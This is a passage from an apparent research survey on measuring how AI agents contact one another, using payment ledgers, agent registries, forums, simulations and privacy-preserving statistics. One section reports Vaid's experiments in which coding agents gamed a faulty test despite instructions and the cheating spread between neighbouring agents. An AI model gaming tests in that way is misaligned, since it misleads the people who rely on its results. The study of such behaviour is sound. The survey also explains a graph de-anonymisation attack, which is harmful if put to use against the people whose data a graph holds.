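- 63.8% were internal to a group of linked wallets, usually ones that the same source had funded.
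- 15.0% reached a recipient outside any group the researchers could identify.

In one of the internal groups, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder. Such traffic is cheap to produce. The facilitators paid about $356,000 in network fees for all 136.7 million payments, or about a quarter of a cent per payment.

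Linked wallets don't prove fraud. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one account, and Ling and colleagues don't claim that each group of linked wallets has a single owner. But treating each wallet as an independent agent would clearly be wrong, because the top 112 payer wallets account for half of all payments, and merging linked wallets reduces that number to three operators.

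Deleting the payments made within groups would remove most of the traffic but keep most of the wallets in the contact graph. Only 15% of payments left their group, but 457,400 of the 491,587 payers made at least one of them. Many of those wallets may still belong to an operator's scheme. A statistical model that the researchers trained on human judgements labelled 88% of them as behaving like manufactured traffic. They treat this estimate cautiously because genuine agents also make small, identical, automated payments.

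Even a genuine payment is only indirect evidence of contact between agents. An ordinary script or a person's software can also pay through x402. The seller may be a plain database, and many agents may share one wallet.

Sharing a seller, like sharing a tool server, does not necessarily put two customers in contact. Linking the 337 wallets above through their common recipient would create 56,616 links, but the ledger doesn't record whether any text passed between the buyers.

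### Registered identities

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on blockchains. Each registration gives an agent an identifier and can list its services, and others can attach feedback to it. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered identities on 26 blockchains in August 2026. This count can't be treated as a census of agents, because a registration isn't evidence that anything is running.

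The feedback records suggest that many registrations are placeholders. BNB Smart Chain has 238,206 identities, more than any other network, but only 11,705 feedback records. Even if each record were for a different identity, 95% of the identities there would have none. By the same reasoning, at least 66% of registered identities across all networks have no feedback. Base is the exception, with about 10 records per identity.

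This is indirect evidence, since an agent can work without anyone reviewing it. A direct test would be to open each registration, check whether it names a service, and try to reach that service. Jin and colleagues did part of this. They found that 20,922 identities, or 5.4%, list an MCP service. They then sampled such identities on three networks and looked up their 605 wallets. Of these wallets, 74% had sent at least one transaction since January, and on BNB Smart Chain 91% had. Scarce feedback on that network therefore does not mean that every registration there is inactive. Some of the transactions may be the owner's rather than the agent's, because the researchers used the owner's wallet when an identity had no separate one.

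Feedback records could in principle supply links from the wallets that leave feedback to the agents they review. The published totals for each network don't show how many different wallets left feedback or how many agents each wallet reviewed.

### How far public agents resemble agents inside firms

Neither public forums nor payment ledgers provides a good sample of agents working inside firms. They fall short for different reasons, so combining them would not fix the problem.

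On Moltbook, the feed largely determines who meets whom. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between accounts happened when one commented on a new post with few upvotes, and 0.8% happened when one mentioned the other by name. Inside a firm, contacts depend on which agents may open a document, which ones an orchestrator calls, and who set up the inboxes. Agents in a firm also tend to have continuing jobs, whereas the typical Moltbook account is active for only a few minutes.

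The graphs can still have similar shapes. Moltbook has hubs surrounded by less connected accounts, and the 34-agent organisation that MSR Research described has a similar structure, in which every logged message involved one of two agents. But the organisation's hubs exist because its operator routes work through them, while Moltbook's commenting hubs include accounts that flooded the forum with automated comments. Similar degree distributions would therefore not show that the same process produced both graphs. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that data from a single forum cannot separate agents' habits from the effects of the forum's design.

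Payment ledgers miss most work inside firms because colleagues' agents have no reason to pay one another. For example, an office's email agent passes bug reports to the coding agent for free. A ledger could record an agent buying data from another company, but there is little sign of this on x402 so far. Of the $44.1 million that Ling and colleagues traced, only $187,861 demonstrably went to an advertised service from a payer outside the seller's group. As much as $20.3 million could still be genuine trade, since many recipients are unnamed.

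Researchers should therefore not use the mean degree from Moltbook or x402 as an estimate for agents in general. The data are more useful for testing methods. The posts and comments that Lu and colleagues used are public, so a researcher could build a graph from them, delete all but 100 comments per post, and measure how much the degree distribution changes. A firm could run the same kind of test on its own logs and would learn more about the agents it cares about.

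## Using simulations and controlled agent populations

A simulation can record every contact between agents, but the researcher decides much of what that record will contain. Researchers can fix who is able to contact whom and study what passes between agents, let agents choose their own contacts and study the network that forms, or generate artificial records to test a measuring method. The number of contacts an agent has, called its degree, is a finding only when agents choose their contacts, and even then it depends heavily on what the researcher shows them.

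### Fixed contacts

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether cheating spreads between coding agents. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, committing to a design and predictions before each one began. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution fails, and were instructed not to get around it.

Vaid ran an experiment on 12 networks of 256 agents. Some networks were grids, in which an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. In others, Vaid reshuffled the links. Over five rounds, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

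Vaid designed the networks so that every agent read the work of six others. The mean in-degree is therefore 6 and the second moment is 36, the lowest possible for that mean. Neither number is evidence about deployed agents. The experiment also can't show what a hub would do, because the planted cheater had only six neighbours.

A controlled experiment can measure how often contact between agents changes their behaviour. On one problem, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the cheat first spread, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, no agents cheated, although they had the same kind of contact. All these agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. To predict spread among deployed agents, a researcher would need these rates for the deployed models and their tasks, as well as a degree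 distribution from another source.

Vaid's total of 20,111 agents counts each agent again in every round. The 256-agent networks therefore contribute 9,167 to the total but had only 2,292 distinct agents, excluding the planted ones.

Researchers can also run simulations on an existing network. Sreedhar and colleagues placed up to 1,005 simulated agents on a real email network and tested an inbox that gives priority to messages carrying a refundable deposit. When only half the agents adopted the inbox, searches that agents forwarded to one another achieved 5% of what they achieved under full adoption, compared with 42% for one-step searches. This shows how the network affects a search, but the number of contacts comes from the email data.

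A small design choice can change which agent has the most contacts. In the simulator that Tsoukatos and colleagues built, a central agent normally exchanges messages with every other agent. When they put two of its five helpers in charge of the other three, the central agent had only two contacts, while one of the lead helpers had three, the most of any agent.

### Letting agents choose

De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment in which agents formed their own links. Using OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, they grew networks one agent at a time, some to 2,000 agents or more. Each new agent received a list of all existing agents in random order, each with a random three-character name and its current number of connections, and had to connect to a fixed number of them.

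The researchers then varied whether newcomers saw the connection counts and whether the existing agents kept their names or swapped them at random before each arrival:

| | Counts shown | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agents keep their names | A handful of agents receive nearly all the links | A broad range of degrees, with some late arrivals becoming hubs |
| Agents swap names | A few hubs and many agents with few links | A narrow range of degrees, as in a random network |

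When the counts were hidden, hubs formed because the model favored certain strings of letters, and swapping the names removed the hubs. When the counts were shown and the names swapped, the share of agents with degree k was roughly proportional to k to the power −1.93, which De Marzo and colleagues compare to networks such as Twitter. Deployed agents and tools keep their names, so a preference for some names could create real hubs, but GPT-3.5's choices among three-character strings are little help in predicting which names would become hubs.

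The experimenter still sets the mean degree in such an experiment. If every newcomer forms two links, the mean will be about 4 whichever agents they link to. The experiment can only measure how unevenly the links are distributed, which can vary enormously. In a network of 1,000 agents, the second moment of the degree distribution would be about 16 if the links were spread nearly evenly and 1,996 if 998 of the agents all linked to the other two.

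In later experiments, Papachristou and Yuan (2024, *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*) grew networks of 200 agents and showed each newcomer the existing connections. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 tended to choose the best-connected agent, which produced star-like networks. GPT-3.5 had a weaker preference for well-connected agents.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, grew networks of 1,500 agents. Each new agent chose its connections from a random list of 10 or 50 members that showed how many connections each member had. Models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all behaved much like a simple rule that picks the best-connected members on the list. The researchers suggest that the models may have done this because connection counts were the only information they had. When the prompt also gave a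 trait such as political orientation or religious practice, the models no longer prioritized popularity alone and often chose members who shared the trait.

Papachristou and Yuan also found that similarity usually outweighed popularity when models chose connections in real networks of students and phone users. In a company's network, models playing employees often chose managers. All these models are several generations old, so researchers should repeat the experiments before relying on the size of any effect.

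### Separating names, order and popularity

Popularity can affect agents' choices even if they never see a count. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform where 500 agents running on GPT-4o mini could post, repost and follow one another for 10,000 steps. Each agent's timeline had five posts from accounts it followed and five from other accounts, and the platform favoured much-reposted posts when choosing the latter. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. These are averages over five runs:

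| Version | Mean followers | Followers of the most-followed account |
|---|---|---|
| Original platform | 6.9 | 203.4 |
| Follower and repost counts hidden | 8.4 | 189.8 |
| Posts from other accounts shown newest first | 6.9 | 56 |

Hiding the counts made little difference to the largest hub, but showing the newest posts first cut its followers by almost three quarters without changing the mean follower count. The most-followed account alone adds about 83 to the second moment of follower counts in the original version, but only about 6 with the newest posts first. This result is compatible with De Marzo and colleagues' because their newcomers saw every agent, whereas this platform favoured popular accounts before an agent chose whom to follow. Follower links also miss some contacts, since half of each timeline came from accounts the agent did not follow.

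The order of a list matters for tools as well. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) asked five models to choose between tools that did the same job. When the tools differed only in their names, the models often picked the first one listed. Input fields had a stronger effect. Renaming an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id" reduced the tool's share of choices to between 1% and 10% in two-tool comparisons. If thousands of agents receive the same list in the same order, a ticket tracker could become a hub simply because it is listed first.

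*BiasBusters* (2025) separates the effect of list order from preference for particular tools by running each query five times and rotating a list of five interchangeable tools, so that every tool appears once in every position. A link-formation experiment should do the same, and also swap names and hide popularity counts in separate runs.

If options arrive over time, an experimenter would need to vary response times as well as rotate the order of the list. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

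The rules of an experiment can also help create the hubs. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), 100 agents exchanged information to answer questions or debate. The researchers report that already prominent types of agent attracted more connections. However, a central program proposed the pairs, and it favoured types that already had more communication. The agents decided only how strong each proposed connection should be. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that both the program and the agents shaped the result. Proposing all agents equally often would show how much of the effect came from the agents' own decisions.

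### Messages in teams and shared channels

Agents working on a task may choose contacts according to their roles. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), every agent could message any other. In teams of the most capable model, under one set of instructions, 84% of messages went from workers to the lead. Workers sent one another less than one message per task, even when instructed to collaborate.

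Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a group of nine agents with no lead. Each agent played its own copy of the game Pokémon Red for about 36 hours, and all nine shared a chat channel. They wrote 7,711 posts, of which 72% named no other agent. The other posts contained 3,055 addressed messages, counting a post once for each agent it named. One agent, opus-5, sent 1,656 of these messages (54%) and received 1,023.

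This makes opus-5 a hub by number of messages but not by degree. New posts appeared in every player's updates, so each agent very probably had contact with all eight others. If only addressed messages count, contact occurred in 52 of the 72 possible sender-recipient pairs, an average out-degree of 5.8 out of a possible 8.

The spending limits also differed, from $4 for one agent to $240 for opus-5, and five agents stopped early because they reached their limits. This doesn't fully explain the imbalance, because opus-5 addressed 166 messages per 100 posts, compared with 70 for the next-highest agent. But this was one episode, and Cassel and colleagues treat the result as an observation rather than an estimate.

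Experiments like these can show that a mechanism can produce hubs, and which change removes them. They can't be used to estimate how many contacts a deployed agent typically has, because deployed agents often don't choose their own contacts.

### Testing a measuring method on synthetic graphs

Synthetic records are useful even if no agent behaves like them, because the researcher knows the right answer. Tsoukatos and colleagues suggest using their simulator to create artificial datasets of normal and abnormal traffic. A test of a method for estimating degrees would go as follows:

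1. Generate a graph and record its true mean degree and second moment.
2. Generate events along its links, such as messages, reads and their times.
3. Delete events in the way the real source would lose them.
4. Give the estimator only what remains, plus anything a researcher would really know, such as the sampling rate.
5. Subtract the true value from the estimate and divide by the true value to get the relative error.
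6. Repeat this several hundred times with new random draws, and report both the average error and its spread.

The third step, deleting links, needs the most care because real sources do not lose links at random. A cap on comments removes links at the hubs, a sample of traces misses rare contacts, and one provider's records omit agents that use only other providers. The researcher should delete links in the same pattern as the source under study loses them.

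Many runs are necessary because a method can be right on average and badly wrong in most individual cases. Take the earlier population of 1,000 agents, where 990 have 4 contacts and 10 have 200, so the true second moment is 415.84. Suppose an organisation can find every contact of 100 randomly chosen agents and uses their average squared degree as its estimate:

| Hubs in the sample | Share of runs | Estimated second moment | Error |
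|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 16 | −96% |
| One | 39% | 415.84 | 0% |
| Two or more | 26% | 815.68 or more | +96% or more |

The average error is zero, but each estimate is either almost exactly right or very wrong, depending on how many hubs the sample happens to include. More refined estimators need the same test.

The choice of graphs can decide the result in advance. If an estimator assumes that degrees follow a power law, testing it only on power-law graphs mainly checks the arithmetic. A researcher should keep fixed what is known, such as the number of agents, and vary what isn't. A reasonable set would include:

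- a graph where every agent has about the same degree, like Vaid's grid;
- a graph with random links;
- several graphs with hubs of different sizes, including one where a single orchestrator handles most contacts;
- a graph where contacts arise through shared documents or tool servers, which creates dense groups;
- a real record, such as Moltbook replies or a firm's own logs, treated as if it were complete.

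Each of the estimator's assumptions should fail in at least one graph. It also helps to choose the graphs before seeing any results, and to have one person generate them while another runs the estimator without knowing the correct answers.

The researcher next checks whether each graph, after the deletions, could have produced the real record. If the real record contains an agent with 300 contacts, the researcher can discard a graph whose largest degree is 50. The remaining graphs may still have very different second moments. Suppose a source lists at most 100 readers for each agent, and that 990 agents have 4 readers each and 10 have 200 each. If those ten had 400 readers each, the source would still list 100 for each of them and 4 for each of the others, but the true second moment would be 1,616 instead of 416. No estimator that uses only the listed counts can distinguish the two cases.

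The researcher should therefore publish the errors for each surviving graph separately. An average would depend on how many graphs of each kind the researcher chose to include, and could hide the method's failure on a particular graph.

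## Finding what privacy rules allow to be measured

Companies can rarely publish a real contact graph in full, as researchers can with a simulated one, because the links are sensitive even without any message text. If the office's coding agent starts exchanging messages every night with agents at a larger software company, anyone who sees the link can guess that one firm has become the other's customer or supplier. Links inside the office show how the office works, for example that bug reports reach the coding agent through a single document.

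### Recognising agents from the shape of the graph

Replacing names with random numbers doesn't make a graph anonymous. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, matched accounts in an anonymised Twitter graph to accounts on the photo-sharing site Flickr, using only the pattern of links. The attack works like this:

1. Start with some accounts already known to be in both graphs, called seeds. Narayanan and Shmatikov used 150 pairs, all with at least 80 links on Flickr.
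2. Take an unmatched account in one graph, and find the account in the other graph whose contacts best match its own, judging by the pairs matched so far.
3. Accept the match only if it clearly beats the runner-up and also holds in the opposite direction. Then use it to find more matches.

The results were checked against about 27,000 accounts that could be matched by name or username. Although less than 15% of these users' relationships appeared on both sites, the attack identified 30.8% of the accounts correctly. It identified 12.1% incorrectly and left 57% unmatched. These percentages give more weight to accounts with more links.

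An attacker may find it easier to get seeds in an agent graph, because a tool operator already knows which accounts call its server and could use them to identify others. Hubs are also good starting points because few agents have a similar degree. But a thousand copies of one product that all use the same three tools would be hard to tell apart. The success rate for agents could therefore be much higher or lower than for Twitter users.

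### Contracts, secrecy and data protection law

Some customers have contracts under which the model provider keeps none of their requests. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Anthropic's tool for summarising how people use Claude, excluded these customers and left all business customers out of its published results. Anthropic's later study of tool calls did include business software that uses its public API. But a provider can't count contacts from requests it has deleted, so it would have to count them as they happen, if the contract allows even that.

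Tamkin and colleagues say that competition also discourages providers from releasing usage data, because rivals could learn about their customers from it. For security reasons, Anthropic doesn't disclose how many groups Clio sorts conversations into, since knowing the number could help people keep coordinated abuse too small to detect.

European data protection law applies to information about identifiable people. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary of new draft guidelines, data are anonymous if they don't relate to a person or if nobody can identify the person. A link between two companies' billing agents may not relate to anyone, but a link from an employee's assistant to a clinic's booking agent does. The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. A graph with numbered accounts might be anonymous for most readers but not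 for a tool operator that can compare it with its own logs.

The draft guidelines come from the EDPB (2026), the European Data Protection Board, and give three criteria for anonymous data. A detailed contact graph could fail all of them:

- **No record isolation.** No combination of details should be unique to one person. A personal agent with exactly 4,812 contacts probably is unique.
- **No linkage.** Nobody should be able to match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere, which is what Narayanan and Shmatikov did.
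- **No inference.** The data should not support a specific conclusion about an individual, such as that someone whose agent contacts a debt adviser has money problems.

The final rules may differ. The law firm SKW Schwarz reports that the consultation ran until 30 October 2026 and that in July the EU was still negotiating changes to the law, including ones that concern the definition of personal data.

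### What minimum group sizes remove

Clio uses Claude to summarize each conversation, leaving out private details, and then groups similar summaries. It drops any group with too few accounts or too few conversations. Claude then describes the remaining groups, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information.

A link between two particular agents involves at most two accounts, so any rule that requires a minimum of more than two accounts removes it. Such a rule also removes contact through a firm's private tool server. Even a system in which an orchestrator directs 500 agents counts as one account if they all share it. Only contact through resources that many unrelated customers use is likely to remain measurable.

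Minimum group sizes can also remove hubs from a degree distribution. In the earlier population, 990 agents have 4 contacts each and 10 have 200. If a provider published the number of agents at each degree but dropped any group smaller than 50, the ten hubs would be missing from the data, and the second moment would appear to be 16 instead of 415.84.

Dropping a group from published data doesn't always hide its size. Anthropic's appendix to a 2026 report on outside research gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining conversation must be in the suppressed "high" category. A provider that published the total number of agents and the size of every degree group except the hubs would reveal the number of hubs in the same way.

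Anthropic also had outside auditors try to identify users from its published groups. The auditors couldn't identify any users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum sizes substantially and remove distinctive phrasing from the descriptions. These changes would make the data less useful for studying contact, because a researcher needs to know which tool the agents share.

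These protections have no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that a determined attacker can get past them, though Anthropic considers such attacks impractical against its live system.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs that could include contacts between agents. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and major modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require both the system's provider and the organisation that deploys it to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The provider is the company that supplies the high-risk system, which may not be the company that supplies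 the language model.

These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas on this year's amendment.

The logs will probably be of limited use for measuring the whole population. An agent that screens job applicants would usually be high-risk, but the office's coding agent would not. A log could also meet the requirements without identifying which agent wrote the text the system read, and the Act doesn't require companies to publish their logs.

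### Protecting a link or an agent

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A randomised method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

If ε is 1 and δ is 0, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The usual method is to add random noise whose scale is proportional to the largest change one record could make to the answer, divided by ε.

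On a graph, a record can be a single link or an agent with all its links. *Efficient Lipschitz Extensions for High-Dimensional Graph Statistics and Node Private Degree Distributions* (2015) defines privacy protection for both. Protecting single links hides whether the office's agent had contact with a particular company. It does much less to hide that an agent is a hub, because the guarantee weakens with each additional link. If ε is 1 for one link, it is 200 for a hub's 200 links together, which is practically no protection.

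Protecting a whole agent takes much more noise. This table shows the average size of the noise for the population of 1,000 agents when ε is 1:

| Statistic | True value | Noise to protect one link | Noise to protect one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean degree | 5.96 | 0.002 | 2.0 |
| Second moment | 415.84 | 4.0 | 2,993 |

The noise has to be large enough for the worst case, in which one agent has contact with all 999 others. That agent's squared degree would be 998,001, and its links would also raise every other agent's degree. No agent in this population has more than 200 contacts, but the publisher can't reduce the noise to match, because the amount of noise would then reveal how many contacts the most connected agent has.

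### Limiting contacts before adding noise

A publisher can reduce the noise by limiting how many contacts it counts for each agent. With a limit of 50, the second moment becomes 0.99 × 16 + 0.01 × 2,500 = 40.84, about a tenth of its true value, while the mean falls only from 5.96 to 4.46. The epidemic threshold calculated from these figures is 0.109 instead of 0.014, so a harmful instruction would appear to need nearly eight times the transmissibility it actually needs to persist.

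A higher limit keeps the hubs but needs more noise. The noise figures below are the best a method could hope for when ε is 1. The last column is for a population with a million agents and the same degree distribution:

| Limit on contacts | Second moment after the limit | Noise with 1,000 agents | Noise with 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40.84 | 7.5 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 415.84 | 120 | 0.12 |
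| None | 415.84 | 2,993 | About 3 million |

A large population therefore helps a lot if its hubs stay small. But the error from setting the limit too low doesn't shrink as the population grows, and the publisher can't choose the limit by looking up the largest hub without losing some privacy.

A single dominant hub is harder to measure. When ε is 1, the noise is about three times what one agent at the limit adds to the second moment, so one such hub can't stand out, though ten together can, as in the second row. Any method that protects each agent has to hide whether a particular agent is present. If one orchestrator accounts for most of the second moment, no method can report that moment accurately and also protect the orchestrator.

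Capping each agent's count at 50 is also not enough to reach the noise levels in the table, because an agent's links also appear in its contacts' counts. An agent with 999 contacts could still raise 999 other counts by one, and the noise would have to be about 101. Deleting links until no agent has more than 50 creates a different problem, because adding one agent can change which links the publisher deletes elsewhere in the graph. The 2015 method uses a Lipschitz extension, a substitute statistic that equals the true one on every graph within the limit and changes only slowly on all other graphs.

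### Published methods and their accuracy

Protecting individual links is much easier. *PrivGraph* (2023) cites a method by Hay and colleagues based on constrained inference. The publisher sorts the degrees, adds noise to each, and adjusts the noisy values to restore the order. Adding or removing one link changes two degrees by one each, so the average noise per degree is 2 when ε is 1. In the running example, the adjustment would average out most of the noise among the 990 agents with 4 contacts, and a hub's degree of 200 would typically be off by 1% or less.

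These methods assume that one trusted organisation holds the graph. *Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) studies the case where each participant adds noise to its own list of contacts before sharing it. *Crypto-Assisted Graph Degree Sequence Release under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) uses cryptography to help publish degrees without a trusted collector. Both approaches would suit agents that belong to different companies, but results are usually less accurate when each participant adds noise separately.

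For AI usage data, the best-documented private method is Urania, which Liu and colleagues at Google designed as an alternative to Clio. It groups conversations with a differentially private method, picks common keywords for each group from noisy counts, and has a language model write a summary from the keywords alone. They tested it on a public set of conversations:

| Setting | Total ε | Groups | Share of topics covered |
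|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest protection | 17 | About 3,700 | 72.3% |
| Strongest protection | 5 | About 300 | 7.8% |

The topics come from summaries produced by a simplified version of Clio with no formal privacy protection. Even the stricter setting, an ε of 5, allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 148, so neither setting gives a strong formal guarantee. When a language model compared individual summaries, it still chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. Good summaries are therefore not evidence that a private dataset is complete, and a contact study that uses one could easily miss less common tools.

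Urania protects each conversation individually, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem. This matters for agents because a busy one can produce thousands of conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google's later use of Urania on real requests for images.

Urania also improves on a fixed minimum group size by adding noise to the size before comparing it with the minimum. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) does the same with a minimum of 50. If ε for this step is 1, a group of 50 passes about 73% of the time and a group of 48 about 10%. A reader who sees the group can't tell whether it passed because of one particular member.

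Existing methods mostly publish separate counts for each attribute, according to *SHIP* (2026). Separate counts of accounts and tool servers wouldn't show which accounts used which servers.

### Counting shared contacts between two firms

The two model providers in the earlier example, with 400 and 300 accounts on the same tool server, could find their exact number of distinct customers without showing each other their customer lists. Replacing each name with a standard code wouldn't be safe, because either provider could compute the codes of all likely customers and look for matches. A standard cryptographic method, called private set intersection, avoids this:

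1. The providers agree on an identifier, such as the customer's web domain, and on a way to turn each identifier into a number x.
2. Provider A raises its numbers to a secret power a, shuffles them and sends them to provider B. B does the same with its own numbers and a secret power b.
3. B raises A's numbers to the power b, shuffles them again and returns them. A raises B's numbers to the power a.
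4. Since (x^a)^b = (x^b)^a, a customer on both lists now has the same number on both. A counts the matches.

The arithmetic uses a number system in which working out the secret powers is infeasible. If A finds 150 matches, the two providers have 400 + 300 − 150 = 550 distinct customers. The method would fail to match a customer that uses a different domain with each provider. It could also count how many outside agents or tool servers have contact with both of two firms.

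The method still reveals the length of each list and the number of matches. A dishonest provider could also submit one real customer and 399 invented ones, and a result of 1 would then reveal that its rival serves that customer. Adding noise to the result and limiting the number of runs would make this harder, and an auditor could check that the lists are genuine.

Firms could also combine their records into one graph. Narayanan and Shmatikov cite a method by Frikken and Golle for assembling an anonymous graph from pieces held by different participants. But the finished graph would be vulnerable to the attack used on Twitter's graph, so it would be safer to compute only noisy degree counts without revealing the graph itself.

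### What would be worth publishing

The distribution of tool servers per account is probably the best statistic for a provider to publish. An account's calls affect only its own server count, so if accounts are grouped by this count, adding or removing one account changes the size of one group by one. When ε is 1, the provider needs to add noise of only about 1 to each group's size, even if some accounts use thousands of servers.

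If the provider grouped accounts by the number of servers they use, with limits that double (4 to 7, 8 to 15 and so on), the published counts would determine the second moment to within a factor of four, apart from the noise. For example, if 990 accounts use 4 servers each and 10 use 200, the true second moment is 415.84, and the counts would place it between about 180 and 699. The provider should publish noisy counts for small groups too, since dropping them could remove the hubs. Researchers would still have to estimate contacts between agents from these summaries.

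The number of accounts per server is harder to protect because one account can call many servers. If the provider counts at most 20 servers for each account, the noise for each server is about 20, which is negligible for a server with 10,000 accounts but too much for one with 15. Publishing often also weakens the protection because the ε values add up. Weekly figures with an ε of 1 each would bring the total to 52 in a year, so a provider should publish figures for only a few carefully chosen time windows.

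Outside researchers may already be able to get some of this data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups each chose questions to run through Clio (now called Anthropic Insights) on roughly 250,000 conversations. They received only the grouped answers. Researchers can also request statistics that a program computes, such as the number of human messages in a conversation. The number of distinct tool servers used in each Claude Code session would be a natural addition.

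Such a study would cover only part of the population, because the pilot excluded business and API customers. Researchers also couldn't follow an agent across studies, since each study draws a new random sample. Anthropic says the pilot was slow and resource-intensive, and it hasn't yet decided how far to expand the programme.

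## Working out how missing data changes the degree distribution

Every source of contact data misses some agents or contacts. Most of these losses shrink or remove hubs, but some ways of collecting data exaggerate hubs or create false ones. The population used in earlier sections shows how large each effect can be. Of its 1,000 agents, 990 have 4 contacts and 10 have 200, so the mean is 5.96, the second moment is 415.84, and the ratio of the second moment to the mean is 69.8. This ratio is the most useful figure to follow because the epidemic threshold is its reciprocal.

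### Losing links at random

Suppose a source records each link with the same probability p, independently of the others. An agent with k contacts then shows a binomial number of them, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin, with mean pk. Averaging over all agents gives the observed degree distribution:

P_obs(j) = Σ P(k) · C(k, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(k−j)

Here j is the observed degree, the sum runs over every true degree k from j upwards, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j contacts out of k. Statisticians call this binomial thinning. Stumpf and Wiuf, in *Sampling properties of random graphs*, derived the formula for networks that lose nodes, and Lee, Kim and Jeong, in *Statistical properties of sampled networks*, showed that it also describes networks that lose links.

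Stumpf and Wiuf also found that thinning multiplies the mean by p and the average of k(k − 1) by p². If a source records 10% of links:

- The mean falls from 5.96 to 0.596.
- The true average of k(k − 1) is 415.84 − 5.96 = 409.88, so the observed average is 4.10.
- Adding the observed mean back gives a second moment of 4.69.

The ratio falls from 69.8 to 7.9. In general, the observed ratio is 1 + p × (true ratio − 1). The epidemic threshold calculated from these data would be 0.127 instead of 0.014, almost nine times too high.

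Thinning also removes agents from the data. An agent with 4 contacts has a 66% chance (0.9 to the fourth power) of showing none, in which case a list of links would leave it out. About 350 of the 1,000 agents would remain, with a mean degree of 1.7 and a second moment of 13.4. Their ratio would still be 7.9, because dropping agents with no visible contacts raises the mean and the second moment by the same factor.

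Many sources lose messages rather than links, so busy links are more likely to survive, as in the earlier example of sampled traces. If a source keeps each message with probability r, a link that carried w messages survives with probability 1 − (1 − r)^w. The thinning formula with a single p is therefore accurate only if links carry similar numbers of messages.

Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020), in *Variation across Scales*, measured data loss on Twitter, whose free data stream delivered at most 50 matching tweets per second. For two weeks in 2019 they tracked the same keywords with a single program, which hit the limit, and with eight programs that divided up the keywords and together collected almost everything. The single program received 52.7% of the tweets but found 74% of the users, because a user is missed only if all of their tweets are.

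The losses were very uneven. The single program received 78% of tweets at one time of day and 41% at another. Within each second, its share ranged from 100% to 6% depending on the millisecond. A model that assumed a uniform rate still approximated the number of tweets per user well. It might work less well for agents, because software on a timer can post at the same point in every second and lose almost all of its messages or almost none.

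Twitter also reported how many tweets it had withheld, and Wu and colleagues found that these reports had a median error below 0.05%. Reports like these let a researcher calculate overall coverage but don't identify the missing messages.

### Losing agents

If a source covers a random 10% of agents, the error in the degree distribution depends on whether the source records all of those agents' contacts. Zhang, Kolaczyk and Spencer (2015), in *Estimating Network Degree Distributions Under Sampling*, call it ego-centric sampling when all contacts are recorded. The recorded degrees are then correct, but as in the earlier example of 100 randomly chosen agents, the sample has a 35% chance of containing none of the ten hubs.

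In induced subgraph sampling, the source records a contact only if both agents are in the sample. A model provider would have this problem if it could match text only between its own customers' agents. Each sampled agent loses about 90% of its contacts, so the results average to the thinned values, 0.596 and 4.69, over many samples, but a single sample can be far from both. If it contains no hubs, its mean will be about 0.2, because about half of the other agents' contacts are with hubs.

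In a directed graph, a data source can record all the links in one direction but only some of those in the other. *Sampling-Based Estimation of In-Degree Distribution with Applications to Directed Complex Networks* (Antunes, Bhamidi and colleagues, 2018) studies networks where sampling a node reveals its outgoing links but not its incoming ones. In one example, Amazon's product recommendations, each product links to at most five others but can receive links from many more, so all the hubs are products with many incoming links, which the sample undercounts.

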